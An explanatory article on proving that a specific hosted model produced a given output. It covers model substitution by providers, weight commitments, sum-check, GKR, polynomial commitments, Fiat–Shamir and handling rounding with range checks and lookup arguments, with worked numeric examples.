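# Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs of machine-learning inference: what can and cannot be proven about a model's computation

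## What is a proof of inference, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A proof of inference is a short piece of data that accompanies a neural network's output. It lets someone check that a specific network produced that output from a specific input, without rerunning the network and, if its owner wishes, without seeing its internal numbers. Cryptographers began developing the underlying methods in the 1980s for computations of every kind, and researchers first applied them to neural networks in 2017. The subject has grown because most people now use large models over the internet, on somebody else's hardware.

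### The substitution problem

When someone pays to query a hosted model, nothing in the reply shows that the model they were billed for produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names two ways this can go wrong: a routing service may secretly pass the request to another model to save money, or an attacker may tamper with the stream of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

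Large models are expensive to run, so a provider saves money by running something smaller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family when the customer pays for 405 billion, a fine-tuned variant, a model from another family, or a quantized copy, which replaces the original floating-point numbers with lower-precision ones, usually integers. Some substitutions have innocent causes, such as rerouting under heavy load, but the customer cannot tell these from the others.

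Undisclosed changes are common enough to measure. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sampled text from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Their test detects quantization, watermarks and badly implemented settings as well as model swaps, so these differences were not necessarily fraud. The problem appears worse among "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three such resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on the medical benchmark MedQA through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

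Output text alone gives an auditor little evidence of which model produced it. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of its own quantized copy, accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Asking the model to identify itself does not help much either, because a one-line hidden instruction can make it give another name. A provider who recognises benchmark questions can also send those to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one.

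Newer statistical audits do better but still have limits. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, allows for the sampling settings and system prompts that honest providers choose, and counts the replies that still look odd. When a provider sent one request in ten to a different model, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the detection rate was 0.00 even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights to compute the scores, so outsiders cannot use the method on proprietary models. Such a test also cannot show whether a particular reply came from the advertised model,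 because partial substitution cannot be detected from a single response.

An intermediary can also alter a reply before it reaches the user. Many programs reach a model through a router, which gives access to several providers through one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read and rewrite the whole exchange, and a rewritten reply looks like any other to the user. For a software agent that executes the commands it receives, this is much more serious than overbilling.

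Verifiable inference would also help developers protect deployed models against insiders and tampering, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event page of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

### What inference computes

Inference means running a trained network on an input. Training sets the network's weights, which in a large language model are billions of numbers. The architecture specifies how to combine those numbers with the input, including the number, width and order of the layers. Companies often publish the architecture but keep the weights private.

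A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of weights (the biases), and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. In symbols, with y for the numbers entering layer i and y′ for those leaving it:

y′ = σ(Wᵢ · y + bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix, bᵢ its biases and σ the non-linear function. A common choice for σ replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without σ, any number of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. Language models add further operations, which are also mostly matrix multiplications with some non-linear steps in between.

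A language model's final layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 128,256 tokens in Llama 3. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat services usually do, the reply depends on those random choices as well as on the weights and the prompt.

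Once the random choices are fixed, all of this is arithmetic with one right answer, apart from small rounding differences. A customer with the weights and enough hardware could check the result by repeating the arithmetic. Most customers lack the hardware, and for a proprietary model they lack the weights too.

### The statement

The prover makes the proof and is usually the company that runs the model. The verifier checks the proof and might be a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Before any question arrives, the prover publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. The fingerprint can be just a few dozen bytes long, however large the model is. The commitment has to be binding, meaning that the prover cannot find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint. The prover also mixes in a secret random value r to make the commitment hiding,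 meaning that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights. The prover opens a commitment by revealing the weights and the r that produce it.

Every proof of inference then concerns a sentence of this form:

> There exist weights W that open the published commitment c, and the public architecture A with weights W maps input x to output y.

The same thing in symbols is a pair of conditions:

c = Commit(W; r)  and  A(W, x) = y

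Cryptographers call the public part (c, A, x, y and the claim about them) the statement, and the private data that make the claim true (here W and r) the witness. If the provider samples tokens at random, the statement must also specify where the randomness comes from. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could pick whichever outcome suited it.

Both conditions are necessary. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with the second one alone, written as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where θ stands for the weights and ŷ for the output, though elsewhere they specify a committed model. Taken by itself, that equation would stop nobody from cheating. A dishonest prover can always find some weights that turn x into a chosen output, for instance by setting the last layer's matrix to zero and writing the desired answer into its biases.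 What prevents this is the match with a commitment that the prover published beforehand. (Whether the committed weights are the ones a company sells under a given brand name is a separate matter.)

Proving only that suitable weights "exist" is too weak. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so a vast number of different weight sets must share each commitment, even though nobody knows how to find two of them. Weights that open c and yield the wrong output therefore very probably exist. Practical systems instead prove that the prover *knows* suitable weights. Formally, this means that an efficient procedure with full access to the prover's program could extract W from it. A prover who knew two matching sets would have broken the commitment, so unless that has happened, the weights it knows are the ones it committed to.

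The division between statement and witness can vary. A provider might also keep the input x private and publish only a commitment to it, so that an auditor could check a reply without reading the customer's question. More commonly, only the weights are secret. In 2023 Twitter released the code of the algorithm that ranks posts but not the weights of the model inside it. *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023) describes how the computer scientist Daniel Kang built a zero-knowledge proof for that algorithm to show that Twitter could prove a ranking correct without revealing the weights.

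### Four properties and who needs them

Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct output can always convince the verifier, which protects the provider from false accusations. A proof system with perfect completeness never flags an honest endpoint, whereas statistical audits sometimes do. For *API-TAIL*, these false flags occur in up to 6.9% of audits at the worst-affected endpoint.

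Soundness protects the verifier, who must accept a false statement only with negligible probability. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, the first system of this kind for neural networks, give an explicit bound. A wrong result slips through with probability at most

3b(n₀ + n₁ + … + n_L) / p

where b is the number of inputs in a batch, the n's are the widths of the layers, and p is the large prime number that sets the range of the arithmetic, in their case 2⁶¹ − 1. For a thousand inputs and layers with ten thousand neurons in total, that comes to about one chance in 77 billion. This bound holds however much computing power the prover has. Most later systems settle for soundness against provers who cannot break some cryptographic assumption, and cryptographers mark the difference by calling them arguments instead of proofs.

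A false statement here means a false claim about the computation. If a network mistakes a handwritten 4 for a 9, the statement "this network outputs 9" is still true, and an honest prover can prove it. Ghodsi and colleagues note that their system cannot catch such errors and was not designed to.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. This property holds if a simulator given the public statement but not the weights could produce something the verifier cannot distinguish from a real proof. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the weights from the proof itself. The output y is part of the statement and remains visible, so a competitor who collects enough outputs can still train an imitation of the model on them.

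A succinct proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than redoing the computation. Without succinctness, a user with a laptop could not practically check a proof about a model that needs a rack of servers to run.

Which of these properties a provider has to supply depends on its business. If a cloud company hosts an open Llama model, anyone can download the weights, so the company has no need to hide them and a sound, succinct proof is enough. Gao and colleagues observe that most people must rent the largest Llama model from a third party because of its size. These customers lack the hardware to run the model, but they can check a succinct proof without it. *SafetyNets* also assumes that both sides know the weights, and it offers integrity without privacy. A company that keeps its weights secret, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, also needs its proofs to be zero-knowledge. A regulator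 with its own data centre might accept a slow check but is unlikely to accept weak soundness.

### SNARKs and STARKs

Two acronyms, SNARK and STARK, dominate the literature. A SNARK is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message that anyone can check later, whereas older protocols required the verifier to stay online and pose random challenges. The prefix "zk" means that the proof is also zero-knowledge. Some SNARKs begin with a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs afterwards. A STARK, or scalable transparent argument of knowledge, avoids this risk because it relies on hash functions and its setup involves no secret, which is what "transparent" means. STARK proofs are usually longer, however. The two families also tend to describe computations differently. Peng and colleagues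 associate zk-SNARKs with arithmetic circuits, which express a computation as additions and multiplications, and note that zk-STARKs can use these too but often use their own format. A STARK sent as a single message also fits the definition of a SNARK, and many authors use "SNARK" for both.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a law firm pays for a large proprietary model and uses it to summarise contracts.

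1. **Commit.** The provider computes the commitment c from its weights and publishes it, along with the architecture. This happens once per version of the model. In many systems a key-generation step also turns the description of the computation into a proving key for the provider and a verification key for everyone else, both of them public.
2. **Answer.** The firm sends the contract, x. The provider runs the model in the usual way and returns the summary, y.
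3. **Prove.** The provider feeds the proving key, the statement and the witness to a proving program, which outputs a proof. This is the expensive part. It can run after the summary has gone out, so the firm need not wait for it to start reading.
4. **Verify.** The firm runs a checking program on the verification key, the statement and the proof. The program returns accept or reject. At no point does it use the weights.

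*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same sequence for a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. A fingerprint is published first, and each reply then comes with a proof.

The firm has to fill in the statement itself, using the contract it sent, the summary it received and the commitment c it looked up independently. The check then covers all the cases above. If the provider ran a cheaper model, that model's weights do not match the commitment c. If a router altered the contract or the summary, the proof is for a different x or y. In each case the program rejects the proof, but it does not identify who was responsible or which model answered. A router can also drop the proof, which leaves the firm with no reason to trust the reply, and a proof does not stop a router from reading the contract.

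The verifier can check the computation without repeating the arithmetic because the prover expresses it as equations between polynomials. A false equation fails at almost every point, so testing it at a random point is very likely to reveal the error.

### From interactive proofs to neural networks

Researchers first described zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, as part of a new theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The proofs remained mostly theoretical for a long time, because producing one took orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. Cryptocurrency developers later found practical uses for them in hiding transaction details and in checking programs on a blockchain without rerunning each one. In 2017, *SafetyNets* applied interactive proofs to neural networks with three and four layers that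 recognised handwritten digits and speech sounds. The client did between 8 and 80 times less work than if it had run the network itself, and proving added less than 5% to the server's work. To achieve this, Ghodsi and colleagues used networks whose hidden layers squared their values instead of applying the usual non-linear functions. In 2021, *zkCNN* added zero-knowledge to proofs for convolutional networks, which were then standard in image recognition. Peng and colleagues count 27 representative studies up to August 2025, covering proofs of training, testing and inference.

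## How can a verifier check a neural network's arithmetic without redoing it?

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Proofs of inference use the fact that checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing one.

### A random check of a matrix product

Suppose a prover sends a verifier three matrices and states that A · B = C:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]],  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],  C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

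The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (23, 31), so A(Br) is (85, 193). Cr is also (85, 193), so the verifier accepts. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (85, 196) and the check would have failed.

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this check in 1979. The verifier computes only three matrix-vector products, which together take 3n² multiplications for n-by-n matrices. Computing A · B in the ordinary way takes n³. At n = 4,096, a realistic width for a language model layer, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the full product takes about 69 billion.

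The prover must not know r before fixing C. A prover who expected r = (1, 3) could have replaced the second row of C with (46, 49), because 46 + 3 · 49 is also 193. That forgery passes only if the second entry of r is exactly three times the first, which rarely happens when the verifier draws the entries from a large range.

Freivalds' check is not enough for a whole network, however, because the verifier needs all three matrices. The prover would have to send the weights and every intermediate result, none of which the customer wants. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* describes a protocol that the computer scientist Justin Thaler published in 2013 for cases like this, where the matrix product is only a step towards another result. The amount of data exchanged grows with the logarithm of n, whereas Freivalds' check requires n² numbers. The protocol turns the matrices into polynomials.

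### Finite fields and polynomials

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 101, 60 + 50 is 9, and 100 is equivalent to −1 because adding 1 to it gives 0. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 51, because 2 · 51 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. This arithmetic has no rounding, so two correct calculations of the same quantity match exactly. Because the field is finite, the verifier can also choose a number from it at random with every value equally likely.

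A polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere has at most d roots in such a field. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can therefore agree at no more than d points. For example, X² and 3X − 2 agree only at 1 and 2, because their difference is (X − 1)(X − 2). If the verifier compares two different polynomials P and Q at a random point t, then

Pr[P(t) = Q(t)] ≤ d / p

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to polynomials in several variables. Slides from ZKDL Camp, a course on zero-knowledge proofs, state the bound as the polynomial's degree divided by the size of the set from which the verifier draws each variable. *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) describes low-degree polynomials over large fields as "either identical or different almost everywhere". With degree 1,000 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, two different polynomials agree at a random point at most about three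 times in 10³⁶. Freivalds' check is the degree-one case, with an error of at most 1/p.

To apply this to a matrix, the prover and verifier treat its entries as values of a polynomial. If u is the row and v the column, both counted from zero, then the polynomial

Ã(u, v) = 1 + 2u + v

gives the four entries of A at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). It also has a value at points that correspond to no entry, such as Ã(3, 10) = 17. This is the matrix's multilinear extension, the only polynomial that matches all the entries and has degree at most one in each variable. For larger matrices, row and column numbers are written in binary with one variable per bit, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 24 variables. Changing one entry of the matrix changes the extension at almost every point of a large field, so a single random point is enough to expose the change.

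### Sum-check, round by round

The extensions of B and C are B̃(u, v) = 5 + 2u + v and C̃(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv. The verifier picks a random point, say (3, 2), and computes C̃(3, 2) = 121. Setting the row of A to 3 reduces it to the list (7, 8), and setting the column of B to 2 reduces it to (7, 9). If the product is right, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results must also give 121, which it does, since 7 · 7 + 8 · 9 = 121. If C had contained 51 in place of 50, C̃(3, 2) would have been 127 and the check would have failed.

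The claim about a whole matrix is now a claim about one sum. For large matrices that sum has thousands of terms, but the sum-check protocol lets the verifier check it without adding them up.

Four terms are enough to show how it works. Suppose the matrices are four wide and the random point has collapsed them to (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8). The prover claims that 1 · 5 + 2 · 6 + 3 · 7 + 4 · 8 = 70. With the positions numbered in binary by two bits b₁ and b₂, the claim becomes

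Σ (1 + 2b₁ + b₂)(5 + 2b₁ + b₂) = 70,  summed over b₁, b₂ ∈ {0, 1}

The steps below use p = 101, with remainders in brackets.

1. **Round one.** The prover replaces b₁ with a free variable X, adds up over b₂ only, and sends the result, g₁(X) = 17 + 28X + 8X². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then picks a random number, say 3, and computes g₁(3) = 173 (72). The prover now has to show that the sum with b₁ = 3 equals 72.
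2. **Round two.** The prover sends g₂(X) = 77 + 18X + X², in which b₁ is 3 and b₂ is free. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173 (72). It picks another random number, say 10, and computes g₂(10) = 357 (54).
3. **Final check.** The verifier evaluates the original expression once, at b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 10. This gives 17 · 21 = 357 (54), which matches, and the verifier accepts.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In each round the prover sends three numbers, which specify a quadratic polynomial.

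Now suppose that the prover claims 71. It has to send some polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71, such as 18 + 28X + 7X². This differs from the true g₁ and agrees with it only at X = 1 and X = 100. Unless the verifier happens to pick one of those two numbers, the prover starts round two with another false claim to defend. Lecture notes in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) prove that a false sum survives with probability at most

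m · d / |F|

where m is the number of rounds, d the degree in each variable and |F| the size of the field. In the toy example this is 4/101, or about 4%. For 12 rounds in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements it is about 7 in 10³⁸.

The final check is essential because a cheating prover can pass every round and fail only there, as an example in MIT's notes shows. The verifier therefore needs the true values of both extensions at the last random point.

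In Thaler's protocol, the prover computes the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B, by any method and then does about n² more operations to prove the result. When Thaler multiplied two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds, the proof added 0.13 seconds, and the prover and verifier exchanged 288 bytes. The verifier does very little work in the rounds, but it needs about n² operations if it evaluates the extensions of A and B itself.

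Those figures are for multiplying two square matrices. A language model that writes one token at a time multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector, which takes n² multiplications, so the proof takes about as many operations as the inference. When the prover handles many tokens together, the proof again takes fewer operations than the inference. For t tokens, the inference takes n² · t multiplications, while the proof takes a number of operations proportional to n² + n · t.

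### From the output back to the input

A network is a chain of such products. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, now called GKR, that links the checks so that the prover does not have to send the intermediate results.

MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) introduces the protocol through a much weaker method. The verifier asks for the two numbers that the last operation combined, checks that they give the stated output, then picks one at random and repeats the process one layer down. If the output is false but passes the check, at least one of the two numbers must also be false. But if only one is false at each layer, the verifier has to pick it every time, and the chance of doing so over 20 layers is about one in a million. In GKR, the verifier instead asks about the extension of a whole layer at a random point. Since one wrong number changes the extension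 almost everywhere, this nearly always leads to a false claim.

For a neural network, the chain runs as follows:

1. The verifier knows the output y from the statement. It evaluates the extension of y at a random point, which gives a claim about the last layer.
2. The two sides run sum-check on that layer's matrix product. This ends with two claims, one about the layer's weights at a random point and one about the numbers that entered the layer.
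3. The verifier sets the claim about the weights aside and uses the other one as the starting point for the layer below. The non-linear function between two layers needs a separate argument, often a lookup argument, which proves that certain values all appear in a fixed table.
4. At the bottom, the remaining claim is about the input x. The verifier knows x, so it evaluates the extension itself and compares.

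If the claimed output y is wrong, the prover must defend a false claim at each step, until one of these claims contradicts the real input or weights.

In a general circuit, each addition or multiplication combines two numbers, so every sum-check leaves two claims about the layer below, and the number of claims could double with each layer. The protocol in MIT's notes keeps the total at two by running the sum-checks for both claims with the same random numbers. The verifier also needs a compact description of how the circuit is wired, which is easy to provide for matrix products because their wiring is so regular.

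The messages stay short. According to MIT's notes, each doubling of a layer's width adds one round, and each round takes three numbers. For 20 layers of about a million operations each, this is roughly 1,200 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes in a 128-bit field.

### Committing to the weights

The verifier still has one claim left to check for each weight matrix W, which is that the extension of W at the point z equals v. It cannot evaluate the extension because it does not have W. It cannot trust the prover to supply the value, because a dishonest prover would give whatever number made the last check succeed.

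An article by ZKProof (2020), a standards initiative, notes that sum-check by itself is neither zero-knowledge nor succinct when the statement involves a witness. Without further tools, the prover's messages could not be much shorter than the weights. Researchers solved this by combining sum-check with polynomial commitments. *SoK*, a survey of more than 40 zk-SNARKs by Liang, Hu and colleagues, defines these as schemes in which the prover commits to a polynomial f and can later prove its value at any given point. In a proof of inference, f is the extension of the weights and the commitment is the published fingerprint c. An ordinary hash would bind the prover to the weights just as firmly, but it offers no short way to prove the value of f at a point that doesn't correspond to a single weight.

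The best-known pairing-based scheme is KZG, which Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010. Before anyone can use it, a group of participants jointly generates a secret number s and publishes encodings of 1, s, s² and so on as points on an elliptic curve. The participants must then destroy their shares of s. This is the secret setup that some SNARKs need. Nobody can feasibly work out s from the published points, but the prover can combine them into an encoding of f(s) for a polynomial f, and that single point is the commitment. To prove that f(z) = v, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − v is divisible by X − z exactly when f(z) = v. If f(X) = X² + 1, for instance, then f(3) = 10, and X² + 1 − 10 = (X − 3)(X + 3). The prover sends an encoding of the quotient, here X + 3, evaluated at s. The verifier then checks the multiplication with a pairing, an operation that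 can multiply two encoded numbers once. Variants of KZG do the same for polynomials in many variables.

Hash-based schemes have no such secret. The prover evaluates the polynomial at several times more points than are needed to determine it. It hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. The prover can later reveal any one value along with the few hashes that connect it to the commitment. A dishonest prover could have built the tree from arbitrary numbers, so the prover must also show that the values come from a polynomial of low degree.

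The usual test is FRI, short for Fast Reed–Solomon Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity. It repeatedly folds the polynomial in half, as Boneh shows in *FRI and Proximity Proofs* with the example

f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ + 5X⁴ + 6X⁵

In f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ + 5X⁴ + 6X⁵, the coefficients of the even powers form 1 + 3X + 5X², and those of the odd powers form 2 + 4X + 6X². The verifier picks a random r, and the prover adds r times the second polynomial to the first. With r = 10 the result is 21 + 43X + 65X², which has half as many coefficients as f. The prover commits to a list of the new polynomial's values and folds again, until only a constant is left. Each value of a folded polynomial follows from two values of the previous one, so the verifier can check the folding at a few random positions in each list. For example, f(1) = 21 and f(−1) = −3, so the folded value at 1 must be (21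 − 3)/2 + 10 · (21 + 3)/2 = 129, which equals 21 + 43 + 65.

A few random queries can miss a single altered value, so FRI only proves that the list is close to a low-degree polynomial. Closeness is enough because different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points, so only one can be close enough to the list. To prove f(z) = v, the prover runs the same test on (f(X) − v)/(X − z), the quotient that KZG also uses.

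| | Pairing-based (KZG) | Hash-based (FRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of one value | One curve point in the basic scheme, about 48 bytes | Usually tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Setup | Participants must destroy a secret number | No secret |
| Prover's work | Elliptic-curve operations, which are slow | Hashing and small-number arithmetic, which are often faster |
| Verifier's work | A small, constant number of pairings | Grows slowly with the polynomial |
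| Quantum computers | A large one could recover the secret and forge proofs | No known quantum attack breaks it |

Part of the difference in speed comes from the size of the numbers. According to *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026), elliptic-curve commitments need fields of about 256 bits, where one multiplication takes 40 to 100 processor cycles. Hash-based systems can build a field of about 128 bits from much smaller numbers, such as 31-bit ones.

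To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also has to disguise its sum-check messages. In the example above, g₁(0) = 17 reveals part of a sum that depends on the weights. The prover can add a random polynomial to the real one, so that each message looks random to the verifier. It can also send commitments to the messages instead, and prove that the committed values pass the checks.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

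So far the verifier has had to take part in every round, which would be impractical for a provider with millions of customers. But the verifier contributes nothing except random numbers. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to generate such numbers without it, and almost every modern system uses their method. The prover computes each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far, as Kalai (2024), in *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments (SNARGs) for NP*, explains. In the sum-check example:

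t₁ = H(statement, g₁)  and  t₂ = H(statement, g₁, t₁, g₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ replace the random choices 3 and 10, and the statement includes the commitment to the weights. The prover completes all the rounds alone and publishes its messages as one proof. The verifier recomputes the hashes and performs the usual checks.

A prover that changes g₁ to suit t₁ gets a different t₁, because the hash depends on g₁, but it can keep trying in private. The false polynomial 18 + 28X + 7X² works for two numbers out of 101, so a cheater who tried similar polynomials would need about fifty attempts. *SafetyNets* ran with a live verifier, who would notice repeated failures, so an error bound of one in 77 billion was reassuring. That bound would be far too weak against a prover that can make billions of attempts on its own computers. Dao and colleagues therefore give 128 bits as the minimum field size for non-interactive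 sum-check.

Kalai points out that the result is an argument because a cheater can search in this way. GKR suits the transformation because a false claim leads to another false claim in every round with overwhelming probability, so a cheater has no easy round to attack. The standard security analysis treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is.

### Circuits, sum-check and virtual machines

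Most general-purpose SNARKs start from a circuit. A compiler turns the program into a long list of constraints, such as a · b = c, and the prover commits to every value that appears in them. Groth16, from 2016, produces proofs of three curve points, less than 200 bytes in total, but each circuit needs its own secret setup, so a provider would have to repeat the setup for every new architecture. PLONK, from 2019, lets one setup serve many circuits. Halo2, from the same family, adds lookup tables and in its original form needs no secret setup.

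Large matrices are hard to fit into these systems. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices directly takes 69 billion multiplication constraints. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, reduces this number with a random check inside the circuit that combines all the entries using powers of a random number z. With z = 2 and the matrices from the start of this section, the entries of C combine to 19 + 2 · 22 + 4 · 43 + 8 · 50 = 635. The columns of A and rows of B give (1 + 4 · 3)(5 + 2 · 6) + (2 + 4 · 4)(7 + 2 · 8), which is also 635. For an a-by-n matrix times an n-by-b matrix, the number of constraints falls from a · n · b to about a · n + n · b. Even so, Wang had to cut the matrices of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, into small segments, prove each one separately and merge the proofs step by step. The final proof, however, is the same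 size regardless of the network's depth.

The prover in a circuit-based system spends most of its time committing to data and proving that the data is well formed. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest SNARKs use sum-check to reduce both. With GKR, which is built on sum-check, the prover need not commit to the results of the matrix products inside a network, because the protocol reduces each claim about them to a claim about the layer below. Lookup arguments for the non-linear steps still require some extra commitments. With sum-check, the prover's work also grows more slowly with the length of the computation, n. Boneh gives it as proportional to n log n for PLONK with KZG and to n for a comparable system built on multilinear polynomials.

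Measured results support this. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum-check system for the language model GPT-2 and reports a speedup of about 185 times over *ZKML*, an earlier system based on Halo2. Some of that speedup comes from merging constraints and running more of the work in parallel. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also combines sum-check with lookup arguments. It avoids encoding the whole process of text generation in a circuit, because that circuit would either grow with the square of the text's length or need a model of computer memory that takes a lot of computation.

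Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), such as Jolt, SP1 Hypercube and Ceno, are the most convenient option for programmers. A developer writes an ordinary program, and the system proves that a processor executed its instructions correctly. Despite the name, not all zkVMs hide the witness. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* notes that people often say "ZK" for proofs that are only succinct. All three systems use sum-check internally, but they apply it to individual processor instructions, so they lose the shortcut for matrix products. Dao and colleagues use a billion processor cycles as their example of a long program for Jolt. At one cycle per multiplication, a single product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices would take nearly 70 billion cycles.

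Sum-check suits large models because they consist mostly of big matrix products arranged in layers, and it handles both the products and the layering directly. Its proofs are longer than Groth16's and grow with the number of layers. A provider that needs a very short proof can then use a small circuit to prove that the sum-check proof is valid.

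## How are rounding, non-linear functions and text generation proved?

Proof systems work with exact additions and multiplications in a finite field. Language models use floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after almost every operation, and they also need exponentials, division, square roots and comparisons. Finite fields have no direct substitute for these. Division in a finite field gives another whole number, not a fraction such as 0.5. Field elements have no natural order, so a circuit cannot directly test whether a number is negative. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the computing time and memory that these proofs need, and a possible loss of precision, to non-linear operations and the imitation of real numbers.

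*SafetyNets* avoided the usual non-linear functions, but newer systems keep them or closely approximate them. These systems convert every number to an integer. For each difficult operation, the prover supplies the result and evidence that it is correct, which is easier to check than performing the operation.

### Rounding and range checks

Fixed-point arithmetic represents a real number as an integer by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding. At scale 256, 0.7 becomes 179 and 1.3 becomes 333. Their product is 59,607, but its scale is 256², because each factor was multiplied by 256. Dividing by 256 and rounding gives 233, which represents 233/256, or about 0.9102, compared with the exact answer of 0.91.

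The prover does this division outside the proof and supplies the quotient 233 and the remainder −41. The proof then has to cover the equation

59,607 = 256 · 233 − 41

This equation alone does not prevent cheating, because a prover who wanted the answer 200 could write 256 · 200 + 8,407. The prover must therefore also prove that the remainder lies between −128 and 127, which is called a range check.

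The quotient needs a range check too. In the field with p = 2³¹ − 1, multiplying 1,803,550,952 by 256 gives 59,607, so without the check a cheater could claim that 59,607 divided by 256 is 1,803,550,952 with a remainder of zero.

The simplest range check uses bits. To show that −41 lies between −128 and 127, the prover adds 128 to get 87, which is 01010111 in binary. The prover commits to the eight digits, then shows that together they make 87 and that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. This adds eight committed values for every rounding. Sun, Li and Zhang explain in *zkLLM* (2024) that earlier systems based on sum-check relied on such bits, which slowed the prover and limited the functions those systems could handle. Their system, the first designed for large language models, uses lookup tables instead.

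A matrix product needs only one rounding per output entry, because the prover can add up all the products before rescaling. Sun and colleagues use a scale of 65,536, so each rounding changes a value by at most 0.000008. They also postpone rescaling until the next non-linear function. By then some values have a scale of 2⁶⁴, which fits easily in their 254-bit field but would overflow a 31-bit one.

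### Lookup arguments

Suppose the prover has to show, with a lookup argument, that every number in the private list (1, 3, 1, 0) appears in the public table (0, 1, 2, 3). The prover counts how often each table entry occurs in the list, which gives (1, 2, 0, 1). The following two sums are then equal for every X at which the fractions exist:

1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1) + 1/X = 1/X + 2/(X+1) + 0/(X+2) + 1/(X+3)

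The left side has one fraction per list entry and the right side has one per table entry, multiplied by its count. The protocol tests this equation at a random point:

1. The prover commits to the private list and the counts.
2. The verifier picks a random number β to substitute for X. With β = 1, both sides equal 2.25.
3. The prover commits to the value of every fraction. Division is awkward, but checking it is easy, because 1/(β+3) multiplied by β+3 must give 1.
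4. The two sides use sum-check to confirm all these multiplications and the equality of the two totals.

Now suppose the list contains 5 instead of 3. The left side then includes 1/(X+5), which grows without limit as X approaches −5. No term on the right does this, so no choice of counts can make the two sides equal everywhere, though they can still agree at isolated points. For example, the false counts (1, 1, 2, 0) give 13/6 on both sides at β = 1, but they fail at β = 2. The prover must therefore commit to the counts before learning β. In the field that Sun and colleagues use, with a billion values and a table of 65,536 entries, a cheater would have a chance of roughly one in 10⁶² of passing. An honest prover can also fail if β makes a denominator zero, but this is about as unlikely, and it never happened in their experiments.

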